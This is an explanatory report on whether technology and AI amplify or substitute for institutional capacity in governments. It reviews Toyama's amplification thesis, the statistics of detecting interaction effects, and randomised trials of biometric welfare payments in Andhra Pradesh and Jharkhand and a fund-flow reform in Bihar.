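# Does advanced AI amplify institutional capacity or substitute for it?

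## The question and how one could tell

Institutional capacity is an organisation's ability to do reliably what it is meant to do. In governments, it is called state capacity. For decades, governments and aid agencies have tried to raise it with digital tools such as computers for schools, electronic benefit payments, and phones that record whether nurses came to work. Many are now trying artificial intelligence. Researchers have measured the results, which have two competing interpretations. One is that technology multiplies whatever ability and purpose an institution already has, so strong institutions gain most. The other is that some tools do work a weak institution could not do itself, and in those cases weak institutions gain most.

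AI raises the stakes of this question because societies rely largely on institutions to absorb and oversee it. Absorbing AI means taking it into wide use, and withstanding its use by others, without losing control of public functions or suffering serious harm. Overseeing an AI system means finding out what it is doing, judging whether that is acceptable, and correcting or stopping it. If AI only amplifies the capacity institutions already have, it will help least in the countries that need it most. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) argues that AI strengthens an institution's existing capacity but cannot stand in for missing foundations, drawing on deployments such as FarmerChat, a chatbot that advises farmers. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts landslides, whose value depends on whether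 the state can get a warning from a dashboard to a village and then rescue people.

### Capacity and intent

In *Institutional Capacity for Policy Implementation*, written for the World Bank, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) define institutional capacity as the ability of public institutions to implement their specific mandates. They divide it into an organisational side (staff, money, information systems, management) and a governance side (transparency, independence, accountability). They look at single institutions because national averages hide large differences between them. In the World Bank's *Rethinking state capacity*, for example, the share of staff recruited through interviews ranges from 0 to 30 percent across public institutions in Brazil, and from none to nearly all in Ethiopia.

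A clinic's capacity to vaccinate every child in its district consists of a trained nurse, a refrigerator with reliable power, a register of which children are due, and a manager who notices when stock runs low. If any of these is missing, children go unvaccinated, even if everyone at the clinic wants to vaccinate them.

Intent is what the people who run an institution want it to achieve. Suppose a tax office has accurate land records and well-trained valuers, and could send a correct bill to every owner in the city, but its director leaves the governor's friends off the list. The office has plenty of capacity, and a better database would only help the director leave people off more precisely.

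Weak capacity and corruption can look the same from outside, since in both cases the service doesn't arrive. A World Bank study found that corruption explained little of the gap between budgets and finished projects in Ghana's local governments. Unfinished projects cost officials and contractors more than they could have gained from bribes, and the trouble lay in how the governments managed things like personnel and payments. That is a capacity problem, and better management software might conceivably help. Leakage, meaning public money or goods that do not reach the people they are meant for, can come from bad bookkeeping or from theft. Theft calls for a different remedy, usually a bypass, which removes a step where officials could delay, steal or err instead of asking them to perform it better. Paying a pension straight into a bank account is a bypass because no clerk handles the cash.

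Some researchers draw the line between capacity and intent differently. Khemani (2019), in *What is State Capacity?*, puts incentives, beliefs and shared norms at the centre of state capacity itself. If nurses stay at home because they expect their colleagues to do the same, the clinic has lost capacity under the definitions above, since intent belongs to the people in charge, but the case fits them awkwardly. Andrews and Samji (2026), in *Development as Capability Building*, use "capacity" for the stock of resources and "capability" for the power to turn resources into results. Their formula for capability multiplies seven factors, including motivation.

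Williams (2020) argues in *Beyond State Capacity* that capacity is a potential, whereas researchers can observe only performance, which also depends on what staff and politicians choose to do. Studies nearly always have to sort offices into strong and weak by their past results, so some of the "weak" offices may be capable ones whose directors had other priorities.

### Two agencies and four tools

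Amplification means that a tool helps more where capacity is already high, so the gap between strong and weak institutions widens. Toyama defends this view in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011) and elsewhere calls it a law. Substitution means that a tool does work the institution could not do, so it helps more where capacity is low and the gap narrows. A tool could also help all institutions by the same amount.

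Suppose two agencies process benefit applications, and each agency's score is the percentage it handles correctly and on time. Agency A scores 80 and agency B scores 20, so the absolute gap (the difference) is 60 and the relative gap (the ratio) is 4. Both agencies then adopt the same tool. The table shows four possible outcomes.

| Tool | Agency A | Agency B | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
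| None (baseline) | 80 | 20 | 60 | 4.0 |
| Adds 15 points | 95 | 35 | 60 | 2.7 |
| Multiplies by 1.25 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 4.0 |
| Guarantees a floor of 60 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Needs a minimum capacity | 100 | 18 | 82 | 5.6 |

The floor is what a bypass might produce. Software settles the routine cases by itself, so B reaches 60 whatever its clerks do, and A, which was already past 60, gains nothing. In the last row the tool works only with complements, such as electricity, trained staff, good records or managers who act on information. A has these but B doesn't, so B's clerks lose time entering data into a system that doesn't help them, and B ends up slightly worse than it began.

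The middle rows cause most of the confusion. Plain multiplication widens the absolute gap from 60 to 75 but leaves the ratio at 4. Plain addition leaves the absolute gap unchanged and cuts the ratio to 2.7. Two researchers studying the multiplying tool could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether it widened inequality, if one measured the absolute gap and the other the ratio.

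The absolute gap and the ratio could even move in opposite directions. If a tool gave A 16 points and B 8, the scores would be 96 and 28, so the gap would grow from 60 to 68 while the ratio fell from 4 to 3.4. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (Bulbulia, 2024) gives a smaller example, in which one group goes from 5 to 10 and another from 15 to 20. Both gain 5, but the first doubles while the second grows by a third.

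Better data cannot resolve this. If a tool added the same amount *x* to both agencies' rates and also multiplied both by the same factor *k*, then *x* would equal both (*k* − 1) times 80 and (*k* − 1) times 20, which is possible only if *k* is 1 and the tool does nothing. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states the general rule that when two things both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of the two scales. Showing that a gap changed therefore tells us little unless we know whether the gap is a difference or a ratio. For most policy questions Bulbulia recommends differences over ratios, because they relate directly to levels of the outcome. In the example, differences count applicants, so multiplication gives twenty more people in every hundred a proper decision at A and five more at B.

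### Reading a trial

A randomised trial assigns a tool by lot, so that later differences between the groups can be attributed to the tool. For example, a hundred of two hundred clinics might be drawn at random to receive a digital patient register, while the other hundred, the control group, carry on as before. Because the draw is random, clinics with good managers or reliable power are spread about evenly across the two groups. If after a year the clinics with the register vaccinate more children, the register is the likely reason. No one can see what any single clinic would have done in the other group, so a trial yields averages over groups.

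Researchers measure baseline performance before the tool arrives, because a later measurement might already include the tool's effect. They use the baseline to identify which institutions were weak to begin with. Some of the clinics with the worst baselines simply had a bad year and will improve the next year without help. A before-and-after comparison would attribute their recovery to the tool, which would look like substitution. In a trial, similar clinics in the control group recover too, so comparing the two groups removes this recovery from the estimate of the tool's effect.

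Researchers often report results in standard deviations, which give them a common unit for tests with different marking schemes. A standard deviation measures how spread out a set of scores is. When scores follow the usual bell shape, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average, and a gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a pupil from the exact middle of the class to ahead of about 58 percent of it. But the same gain in marks can equal different numbers of standard deviations in different groups. Five extra marks are 0.5 standard deviations where the standard deviation is 10 marks and 0.2 where it is 25, so it is risky to compare strong and weak school systems in these units alone.

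Every estimate also has a standard error, which is roughly how much it would vary if the researchers repeated the draw. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

### The interaction test

To tell amplification from substitution, a trial can fit this equation:

Y = a + bC + dT + eTC

Y is an institution's final result, C is its baseline capacity, and T is 1 if it got the tool and 0 if not. Without the tool, an institution's expected result is a + bC. With the tool, the expected result rises by d + eC, where d is the gain for an institution with zero capacity and e, the interaction, is the extra gain for each additional point of capacity. In terms of the absolute gap between institutions, a positive e means amplification and a negative e means substitution.

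In the example, a is 0 and b is 1, because an agency without the tool stays where it was. The tool that adds 15 has d = 15 and e = 0. The multiplying tool has d = 0 and e = 0.25, which gives 20 points to A and 5 to B. For the floor, e is about −0.67. For the tool with a minimum requirement, e is about +0.37 and d is about −9. To test the relative gap instead, researchers replace Y with its logarithm. A tool that multiplies everyone equally then has e = 0, and one that adds 15 to everyone has a negative e.

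EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a guide from a research network for experiments on governance, points out that the lottery assigns only T, not C. Strong agencies may also be in richer towns with better electricity, so a positive e would show that they gained more from the tool, but not that strengthening a weak agency would make the tool work there. To test that, researchers would have to randomise both in a factorial trial, for instance by giving the tool to half the offices and management training to half, crossed so that some offices get both. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, found that 19 of the 27 factorial trials published in leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017 used a model that leaves out the interactions.

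The choice of outcome can also mislead. In *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms*, Fu and Slough (2024) prove that differences in effect reveal little about the process behind them when the measured outcome is a nonlinear function of what the tool directly affects. Suppose software takes ten days off every case, but the ministry records only whether a case met a thirty-day limit. An office that usually needs 35 days now meets the limit, while one that needs 60 still misses it. The records show improvement only in the faster office, which looks like amplification, even though the software saved both offices the same amount of time.

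### Why an average cannot settle it

The main result of most trials is the average effect. An average gain of 12.5 points could come from amplification, as with the multiplying tool, which gave 20 points to A and 5 to B. It could also come from substitution, with 25 points going to B and none to A, or from a tool that does neither and gives 12.5 points to each.

Researchers often look beyond average effects. Fu and Slough counted 222 quantitative articles in the 2021 volumes of three leading political science journals and found that 56 percent reported effects that vary between groups. But splitting a sample by sex or party doesn't show how effects vary between institutions, and results from even the right split are hard to trust. Fink, McConnell and Vollmer (2014) warn in *Testing for heterogeneous treatment effects in experimental data* that the usual rules for such tests in field experiments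 are likely to produce many false discoveries. With twenty independent tests of a tool that does nothing, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 64 percent. A subtler mistake is to conclude that a tool amplifies capacity because strong offices show a clear gain and weak offices an unclear one. The weak group's estimate may just be noisier, so researchers have to test the difference between the two groups' effects.

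Estimating that difference takes a lot of data. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers a trial split evenly between two kinds of people. The difference between the effects on the two groups, called the interaction, has twice the standard error of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, which Gelman thinks is a reasonable default, it is a quarter as large relative to its standard error, so detecting it as reliably takes sixteen times the sample. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting its average effect then has a 10 percent chance of detecting the interaction. Interaction estimates that reach statistical significance are, on average, more than three times too large.

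The required increase in sample size is smaller when effects differ sharply. The floor in the example gives 40 points to B and none to A, so the difference is twice the average effect, and by Gelman's arithmetic the original sample would be large enough. The multiplying tool would need a sample nearly three times as large. Strong substitution is therefore fairly easy to detect, but mild amplification is easy to miss, and a trial that reports "no significant interaction" was often just too small to find one. The sample size here is also the number of institutions, so a trial of forty clinics with ten thousand patients has a sample of forty.

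### What other evidence can add

Few trials cover the largest systems, and much of the evidence is of other kinds. Theory can help predict the conditions under which each pattern should appear, but not how often those conditions hold. Natural experiments, in which events outside the researchers' control spread a tool almost at random (one district this year, its neighbour the next), can show what happened when a real government ran it at full scale, provided the early districts were similar to the others. Project records show how often governments finish and use what they pay for, including systems abandoned before anyone could evaluate them, but they lack a control group. Comparisons between countries show whether capacity and technology go together, but not which came first. Experiments that give AI to individual workers can measure whether it narrows gaps between them, though an office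 with better clerks may still be badly managed. Surveys and indices record whether a government has the laws, staff and computers it would seem to need, often using information the government itself supplies. Case reports can establish that something is possible and trace how it came about, but they give almost no idea how common it is, since people mostly write up major failures and successes.

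## Theories of why technology amplifies or replaces capacity

The best-known theory of amplification comes from Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who worked at Microsoft Research India from 2005 to 2009, studying how poor people use technology. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that whether projects there made a difference depended on the organisations running them. Competent, committed groups succeeded, while dysfunctional ones failed however good the technology was. He generalised this argument in a 2010 magazine essay, his 2011 paper and his 2015 book, *Geek Heresy*.

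His claim is that technology multiplies what people can already do, in the direction of what they already want. One could write it as

change = tool × capacity × intent

where intent can be negative. An office with almost no capacity gets almost nothing from the tool, and corrupt officials get better at corruption. The opposing view, which Toyama calls additive, is that a computer does some fixed amount of good wherever it lands. His own example, which the World Bank's *Technophiles, beware* quotes, is Digital Green, an organisation that spreads farming advice through videos. What limited its reach was the number of groups already teaching farmers well, and buying more camcorders would not have changed that.

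This is discouraging for aid, because competent, well-meaning people tend to find or build the technology they need. The places where outside efforts to introduce technology could succeed therefore have little need for them.

Toyama's formula doesn't fully support his claim that technology makes the rich "proportionately richer". Multiplying the capacity of the strong and the weak by the same number leaves the ratio between them unchanged, as with the tool that multiplied both agencies' scores by 1.25. The ratio grows only if the multiplier is larger for the strong, and Toyama gives three reasons why it would be.

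### Access, capacity and motivation

Differential access is the most familiar explanation. Technology costs money to buy, run and replace, and companies design for customers who can pay. Much hardware is built for an air-conditioned office with steady power, and almost all the software in use in Africa is in European languages, although the continent has some 2,000 languages of its own. People don't buy products that don't suit them, which gives companies little reason to design for their needs.

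Telecentres were an attempt to solve this problem with subsidies. They were Internet cafés that governments, charities and companies opened in poor villages. Most could not cover their running costs of over $100 a month, and many closed within months or years. In India they usually stood in the busy upper-caste part of a village, which kept lower-caste villagers away. The few that did well almost always had a devoted non-profit or a talented entrepreneur behind them.

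Toyama illustrates differential capacity with a thought experiment. An academic researcher and a very poor farmer from a remote village each get only a computer with an Internet connection and 24 hours to raise as much money as they can for a charity of their choice. The researcher would raise far more, thanks to education, contacts, confidence and practice at organising things. Toyama concludes that the difference must come from the people, since the computers are identical.

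That is true of the totals, but amplification is about how much the computer adds. The researcher would probably raise more than the farmer even if neither had a computer, so the experiment needs a second round without one. The task also favours the researcher, because raising money depends heavily on knowing people with money. If the task were to find which of three markets was paying most for maize, a farmer with an internet connection might gain more, because the researcher has no maize to sell.

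Differential motivation is about what people do with the tool once they can use it. Telecentre customers were mostly young men who played games, watched films and looked at adult content. Toyama doesn't blame them, since highly paid office workers don't spend their evenings on career advice either. He adds that motivation is partly learned, because someone who grows up on a half-acre farm, where pests and weather matter more than effort, has little reason to believe that working harder will help. *Tracing Knowledge Gaps* (Wirz, de León and colleagues, 2025) gives this mechanism some support from a different field. The study linked people's education to records of their web browsing and concluded that gaps in knowledge come mostly from differences in who chooses to follow the news.

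### Politics, schools and the news

Toyama borrowed the idea of amplification from Philip Agre, who applied it to the Internet's role in politics. Agre (2002) argues in *Real-Time Politics* that institutions such as parties and legislatures give people goals and habitual ways of pursuing them, and that people take up a new technology to pursue the same goals harder. Agre calls the combined effect of their actions a force, and these forces can conflict. For example, cheaper opinion research helps both candidates in a race find the voters in the middle, which should make elections closer. It also helps the party that draws the districts make them safe, and in elections to the US Congress this second force far outweighed the first.

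Agre's version therefore allows more outcomes than Toyama's. The amplified forces can break an institution or move its functions to a rival. Agre contrasts this with a "reinforcement model", in which computers leave power with those who already hold it. Researchers reached that conclusion about American local governments in 1982.

For schools, Toyama relies on Mark Warschauer's research. *Technology and Equity in Schooling* (Warschauer, Knobel and Stone, 2004) compared five Californian high schools in poor neighbourhoods with three in richer ones, all with similar numbers of students per computer. Over seven months, the researchers observed 115 hours of lessons and interviewed 64 teachers. At the poor school with the worst problems, nobody used the Internet connections in two computer labs for five months, because no one had told the lab assistants that they could allow it. One teacher there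 had a connection but no computer for a year, then changed rooms and had a computer but no connection. Teachers in the poor schools also avoided setting homework on computers, assuming that about half their students had one at home, when over 80 percent did.

The researchers concluded that technology was amplifying inequality between the schools. But they did not measure what students learned with and without computers, and they chose teachers who already used them. The study is good evidence of how amplification happens, through support staff and small misunderstandings, but it can't show how large the effect was.

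In the oldest of these theories, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* that as mass media bring more information into a society, people of higher status absorb it faster, so the gap in knowledge grows. Less educated people still learn something. They gave five reasons for the gap: better-educated people read more easily, know more to begin with, discuss the news with more people and seek it out more, and newspapers write for them.

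Polls on whether people would reach the moon fitted the pattern. Among college-educated Americans, the share who expected it rose from under 20 percent in 1949 to over 80 percent in 1965, while among those with only a grade school education it reached 38 percent. The gap between education groups was smaller in a town where a strike had stopped the newspaper. College-educated people there answered an average of 0.44 more questions correctly out of 11 than people with a high school education, compared with 1.08 more in a nearby town that still had its paper. But the towns differed in other ways, and nobody had tested their residents before the strike.

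### When a system meets an organisation

Richard Heeks argues in *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries* that a project fails when its design assumes an office very different from the real one. The mismatch is most likely when a system comes from a rich country or from private business, or when its designers expect formal, rational procedure but the office runs on politics and habit. The Communication Initiative's summary of the model lists seven dimensions on which design and reality can differ, including staff skills, management and the values people bring to the work.

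On this account, a modest system built around how a clinic really works could succeed even if the clinic is weak, and a famous hospital could fail with a system built for another country. Technology then amplifies existing capacity mainly because designers usually have strong institutions in mind. But a system that fits an office perfectly changes nothing about it, so the chance of failure grows with the size of the improvement the designers want. A good fit doesn't guarantee success either. Masiero's *The Origins of Failure* examines well-implemented systems that match their users' reality and still disappoint the people who matter most to them.

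The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal offered a different reason in 1990. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, so a firm that does its own research gets better at using other people's. In their theory, amplification is cumulative, because a firm that falls behind also loses the ability to see what it is missing. Similarly, a ministry with no software engineers can't run a complex system or tell a good supplier's offer from a bad one.

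Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why reforms fail, argue that incentives also matter. Governments under pressure to reform can copy the laws, agencies and procedures of successful states without acquiring the ability to do what those forms are for. The copying earns them money and legitimacy, so they have little reason to do the harder work. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock call this a capability trap. They also warn that giving a weak organisation demanding tasks too early can destroy the little capacity it has. A computer system suits this kind of imitation very well because a government can launch it publicly and show it to donors. Andrews and Samji likewise argue that technology in general creates only potential, which has no effect until people have the knowledge, motivation and authority to use it.

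### The weakest step

The case for substitution starts from a theory that its opponents also accept, the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 account of production as a chain of tasks in which one mistake can ruin the whole product. He named it after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If the tasks are independent, the chance of a good result equals the chances of getting each task right, multiplied together.

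Kremer's conclusion is close to amplification. Reliable workers are most valuable alongside other reliable workers, so skill clusters, and small differences in skill grow into large differences in output. But the same arithmetic can favour weaker institutions, for example when paying a benefit takes three steps (registering the claimant, approving the claim and delivering the money) and a new payment system takes over the third and gets it right 95 percent of the time.

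| Office | Reliability of each step | Paid correctly before | Paid correctly after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | 90%, 90%, 90% | 73% | 77% | 4 |
| One broken step | 90%, 90%, 30% | 24% | 77% | 53 |
| Weak throughout | 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.8% | 3.8% | 3 |

In general, the gain is (*t* − *q*) × *R*, where *t* is the tool's reliability at a step, *q* is the office's own reliability at that step, and *R* is the chance that all the other steps go right. A weak office gains more from the first factor and less from the second. The tool substitutes for capacity when it fixes the only unreliable step. When every step is unreliable, the weak office gains slightly fewer percentage points than the strong one, although its very low success rate nearly quintuples.

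It also matters whether the tool takes over a step or helps staff do it. If the software had made each office's own clerks five points more reliable at delivering money, the gain would have been about 4 points in each of the first two offices and 0.2 in the last, so the tool would have amplified existing capacity.

Toyama accepts part of this in his reply to critics of the 2010 essay. He advises investing first in whichever factor is most lacking, which he thinks is nearly always people in the poorest countries. But if the missing factor is a single scarce skill that a machine could supply, then by his rule the machine should come first. A rapid malaria test, for example, lets a health worker diagnose the disease without a microscope or the training to use one.

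A country can sometimes skip a stage in the same way. Many went straight to mobile phones without wiring their villages for landlines. Skipping works when the old stage was only one means to an end, as copper wire was, but not when later stages depend on it, as a digital land registry depends on someone having settled who owns what.

The political scientist Archon Fung raised a related objection in Boston Review, arguing that capacity can be judged only in relation to a particular tool. Fung's three-year-old could find and play a favourite game on an iPhone, but presumably could not have done so on an older computer. Good design lowers the capacity a tool requires, so Fung wants engineers to build deliberately for the least advantaged. Toyama replied that the skilled and well connected will still make better use of any powerful general-purpose technology. Both can be right, because Fung is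 proposing special-purpose tools.

### Information and judgement

Most of the tools these theories are based on deliver information. A website can tell a nurse which drugs treat pneumonia, but the nurse still has to suspect pneumonia, find the page, understand it and decide on treatment. These steps require existing capacity, which is why information so often helps educated people most. A tool that supplies judgement takes over some of those steps. For example, software that examines a chest X-ray and recommends treatment does work that used to require a specialist. In Toyama's fundraising contest, an AI agent that could find donors and write the appeals would remove much of the researcher's advantage, but the researcher would still have wealthy friends to ask.

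Using such a tool well still requires knowing when it is wrong. Suppose a rural clinic's staff diagnose 50 percent of cases correctly, doctors at a city hospital 90 percent, and the software 80 percent. If the clinic accepts every recommendation, its accuracy rises to 80 percent, while the hospital gains only where the software catches its doctors' mistakes, so the gap between them narrows sharply. But if the clinic's patients and equipment differ from those used to train the software, and it is right there only 40 percent of the time, the clinic's accuracy falls to 40 percent and its staff may not notice. Heeks's distance between design and reality matters here as much as it did for older systems.

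In a small early case, Warschauer and his colleagues found that some students still learning English accepted whatever Microsoft Word's grammar checker suggested, without understanding it, and handed in papers that were almost unintelligible. A fluent writer would have ignored the bad suggestions, but the students who most needed the checker's help were the least able to spot its mistakes. A much more reliable checker would have reversed the result, so the direction of the effect for such tools depends largely on how well they handle the weakest users' own cases.

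Judgement also covers only part of capacity. A machine could plausibly supply two of the seven factors that Andrews and Samji multiply together, knowing what to do and knowing how to do it. It is harder to see how it would supply motivation or authorisation. Even an official with perfect advice can't act on it without permission. This matters most for what Andrews and Samji call adaptive capability, the ability to handle problems for which no routine exists, because officials have to win authority and build coalitions as they go.

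### A law or a tendency?

Toyama's 2015 book calls the thesis the "Law of Amplification", according to the AAUP's review, *Challenging the Technological Quick Fix*. The thesis combines claims of very different strength. One is that a tool needs some capacity around it, which is close to a truism because somebody has to operate it. Another is that a tool helps more where capacity is higher, which could be false. Toyama also told an audience at MIT in 2010 that computers tend to hurt schools that don't function well, according to MIT News. That goes beyond the amplification formula, in which a weak but well-meaning school gains a little and never loses, so harm needs a further cause, such as distraction that takes up lesson time.

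Toyama's amplification thesis becomes hard to test when he uses it to explain successes. When critics pointed to M-PESA, Kenya's mobile-money service, he answered that it amplified an existing custom of sending money home to the countryside. That may be true, but then the capacity belonged to the customers, and the policy question was whether the service needed strong banks or a strong state. If every success can be traced to some capacity that somebody already had, no result can count against the thesis. The telecentre evidence has the same weakness, because researchers mostly identified the capable "champions" after seeing which centres survived.

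Toyama also cites an eight-month adult literacy programme in Niger, run by the charity Catholic Relief Services, in which mobile phones improved results. He says the phones magnified a good programme. Comparing the programme with and without phones can't establish that, because phones might have added just as much on their own or to a bad programme. A factorial trial with a phones-only arm could test his claim.

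To refute the thesis, researchers would have to name the relevant capacity in advance, measure it before the tool arrives and independently of the outcome, and find that institutions with less of it gained more. A strong refutation would show this in both absolute and relative terms and in more than one kind of institution. The gains would also have to last after the outsiders running the trial left, since otherwise a competent charity might have supplied the capacity that the weak institutions lacked.

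Research on the knowledge gap, a related hypothesis with a much longer record, suggests that amplification is a tendency rather than a law, since television seems to be an exception. Tichenor and his colleagues suspected that television might even out knowledge because its use depends less on education. *The Communication Effects Gap* (Shingi and Mody, 1975) reported a field experiment with farming programmes in India in which television did seem to have an equalising effect. *What we do and don't know* (Lind and Boomgaarden, 2019) combined research from 1966 to 2018 and found overall support for the knowledge gap hypothesis. Print and especially online media appeared to widen gaps, while television left them unchanged. Media that require more effort from their audience seem to amplify more, as Toyama's second and third mechanisms would suggest.

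The effect may also change direction over time. Another reply to Toyama in Boston Review compares digital technology to steam and electricity, which whole economies needed years to learn to use, and recommends building capacity alongside the technology instead of waiting for it. Tichenor and his colleagues also allowed that a knowledge gap could close. They had little doubt that the 1969 moon landing had convinced nearly everyone, educated or not, that people could reach the moon. A gap can widen while the quick learners are ahead and close once the rest catch up, provided the supply of information or technology doesn't stop first. A trial that ends after a year or two would record only the widening.

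## Trials of digital payments, tax filing and tax assessment

In theory, a weak institution gains most from a tool that takes over the one step it keeps getting wrong. Governments have often tried this with payments and taxes, replacing officials who hand out cash with banks, officials who receive tax forms with websites, and officials who value houses with formulas. Researchers have evaluated several of these changes, mostly in randomised trials, some covering millions of people.

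### Wages by fingerprint in Andhra Pradesh

India's rural employment scheme guarantees each rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. In the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, wages used to pass from the state through district and subdistrict offices to post offices, where workers identified themselves with paper documents. Many workers, especially those who couldn't read, left their documents with the local official who ran the worksites. That official withdrew everyone's cash together and distributed it in the village. An official could report 150 rupees of work for someone who had earned 100, hand over 90 and keep the other 60. Officials could also claim wages for people who didn't exist, or for real people who had done no work and received nothing.

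The state's Smartcards changed who paid the workers and how workers proved their identity. Banks took over the payments and, through contractors, hired women from the villages to hand out the cash. A worker put a card into a small machine and a finger on its scanner, and the machine authorised the payment if the print matched the one stored on the card. The state also used the system to pay pensions to old, widowed and disabled people. Local officials kept the important job of recording who had worked.

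Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, evaluated the change in 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. A lottery assigned 112 subdistricts to convert first and 45 to a control group that converted more than two years later. The researchers compared official payment records with what about 8,000 households said they had received. After two years, only about half of the payments in the first group went to people with cards, so the results reflect a partial rollout.

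Workers spent 22 minutes less collecting each payment, which had taken almost two hours. They also got their money 6 to 10 days sooner. The average wait had been 34 days, and the legal limit was 14. Their earnings from the scheme rose by 24 percent, although the government spent no more. The researchers estimate that leakage fell from about 31 percent of spending to 18 percent. That estimate is imprecise because they had to correct for the many households that hold several job cards, but the simpler comparison of official and reported earnings also suggests that leakage fell.

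Pensions were simpler to pay than wages and leaked much less to begin with. Leakage fell by 2.8 percentage points for pensions and 12.7 points for wages, so the worse-run wage programme gained far more in absolute terms. As a share of initial leakage, the fall was slightly larger for pensions (47 percent against 41).

Most of the recovered wages had been claimed in the names of real people who received nothing. The share of job cards with official payments but no actual earnings fell by about 8 percentage points from 26 percent. The state capped the budget, so officials could not easily make up the loss by claiming more, and they seem to have responded by giving people real work. The share of households with work on the scheme rose by 7 percentage points from 42 percent. The share of households that were wholly invented, about 11 percent, hardly changed because the state kept paying people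 who had no payment card.

Muralidharan and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the new paymasters from that of the fingerprint checks. Payments became faster for everyone in villages that switched, with or without a card, but leakage fell only among cardholders. This suggests that the new paymasters sped up payments and the fingerprint checks reduced leakage. However, the lottery didn't assign cards to individuals, so people who enrolled may have differed from those who didn't.

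The effects did not vary noticeably with how well a village was doing at baseline. That is evidence against both strong amplification and strong substitution, but a trial with 157 subdistricts could easily miss a mild version of either. All the villages also had the same state government, so the trial doesn't show whether a weaker state would have gained as much. The researchers wrote in *Smartcards for smarter payments*, on the website VoxDev, that Andhra Pradesh leads many of its peers in administrative capacity.

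### Grain by fingerprint in Jharkhand

The same three economists later studied a similar technology in Jharkhand, a poorer state in eastern India, where the results were much worse. Indian states sell heavily subsidised grain through licensed ration shops, and low-income households are entitled to five kilos per person each month. The economists explain on the website Ideas for India that the Jharkhand government put an electronic machine in the shops and required people to get a number in Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system, link it to their ration account and scan a finger when they collected their grain. The government later began using the machines' records to calculate how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and reduced deliveries by that amount.

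Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, combined a natural experiment with a randomised trial covering 132 subdistricts and 15 million beneficiaries. Requiring a fingerprint check to collect rations did not by itself reduce leakage. It made collection slightly more trouble for the average household, and people who had not linked an Aadhaar number beforehand lost about a tenth of their benefits. Leakage fell a lot once the government cut deliveries, but people also received less grain. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

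The check did so little by itself because a fingerprint proves that a customer came to the shop, not that the dealer handed over five kilos instead of four, and the dealers hadn't changed. Smaller deliveries did hurt dealers who had been selling grain on the side, but those dealers had already sold the missing stock and could pass part of the shortage on to their customers.

Activists and journalists had been reporting exclusion in Jharkhand for years. According to the Indian news site Scroll.in, the economist Jean Drèze found in government data that cardholders in Ranchi district got only 49 percent of their entitlement after the fingerprint check became compulsory. The Wire, another news site, reported that the state's chief secretary said in March 2017 that the government would cancel every ration card not linked to Aadhaar. It described the death of a girl whose family had lost its card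 for that reason, which the state's food minister confirmed. The government also claimed to have removed nearly 300,000 pensioners from its lists. It would not publish their names, so researchers and student volunteers surveyed removed pensioners in the town of Khunti. They concluded, in the words of The Wire's headline, that the rule had "excluded the most vulnerable".

These reports have no control group. Ration shops in Ranchi may well have given people less than they were owed before the machines arrived, so the fingerprint check may not explain all of the 49 percent. A small survey in one town also can't show how common wrongful removal was across the state. But the reports describe the same harm as the trial, which measured its scale.

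Identity checks can exclude real claimants by mistake. Suppose a benefit list has 1,000 names, 100 of them invented, and a check rejects 95 percent of invented claimants and 5 percent of real ones. It stops 95 false claims and rejects 45 real people. If only 20 of the names are invented, the same check stops 19 false claims and rejects 49 real people. A strict check is therefore most useful where false identities are common, and the programme needs another way to pay the real claimants the check rejects.

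In Andhra Pradesh, people who had no card, or whose fingerprint the scanner didn't recognise, were still paid by hand against a paper list. Muralidharan and colleagues first saw this as a loophole in the design, and it probably did let some invented beneficiaries stay on the list. They later came to think it was a main reason so few people were hurt.

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
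| Benefit | Wages and pensions in cash | Subsidised grain |
| Who hands it over | A new local agent, hired through a bank | The same ration dealer, with a machine |
| People who can't pass the check | Paid by hand | Many lost some or all of their grain |
| Government spending | Unchanged | Cut, using the machines' records |
| Who got the recovered money | Mostly workers and pensioners | Mostly the government |

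The two governments also seem to have wanted different things. Andhra Pradesh was keen to spend its full allocation on the employment scheme, so money that officials couldn't steal went to workers. Jharkhand wanted to stop grain leaking, and treated unexplained stock as a saving. The pace differed too. Andhra Pradesh moved a village to the new system only when at least 40 percent of its beneficiaries had enrolled, and the economists attributed most of the harm in Jharkhand to how the government managed the transition. Because the states, years and benefits also differed, two cases can't show which difference mattered most, but they do rule out a single typical effect of biometric payment. In the report's terms, much of the difference between the two states was intent, and the cards served both governments' aims quite well.

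### Cutting out the middle in Bihar

A reform in Bihar, a large and poor northern state, changed how money reached the villages but not how workers were paid. Under the old rules, a village council got an advance, spent it, and asked for more by certifying that it had spent the money, without naming anyone it had paid. Officials at two higher levels had to approve the request, and refilling a council's account took three months on average.

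The state had already tried to improve this step by telling the districts to top up an account whenever the balance fell below 100,000 rupees. The districts ignored the instruction and went on bargaining with the villages, so the state removed them from the process. Under the new system, a village official entered the names of people who had worked and what they had earned, and the software released exactly that much money to the council. Auditors could then check the names while the workers still remembered the job.

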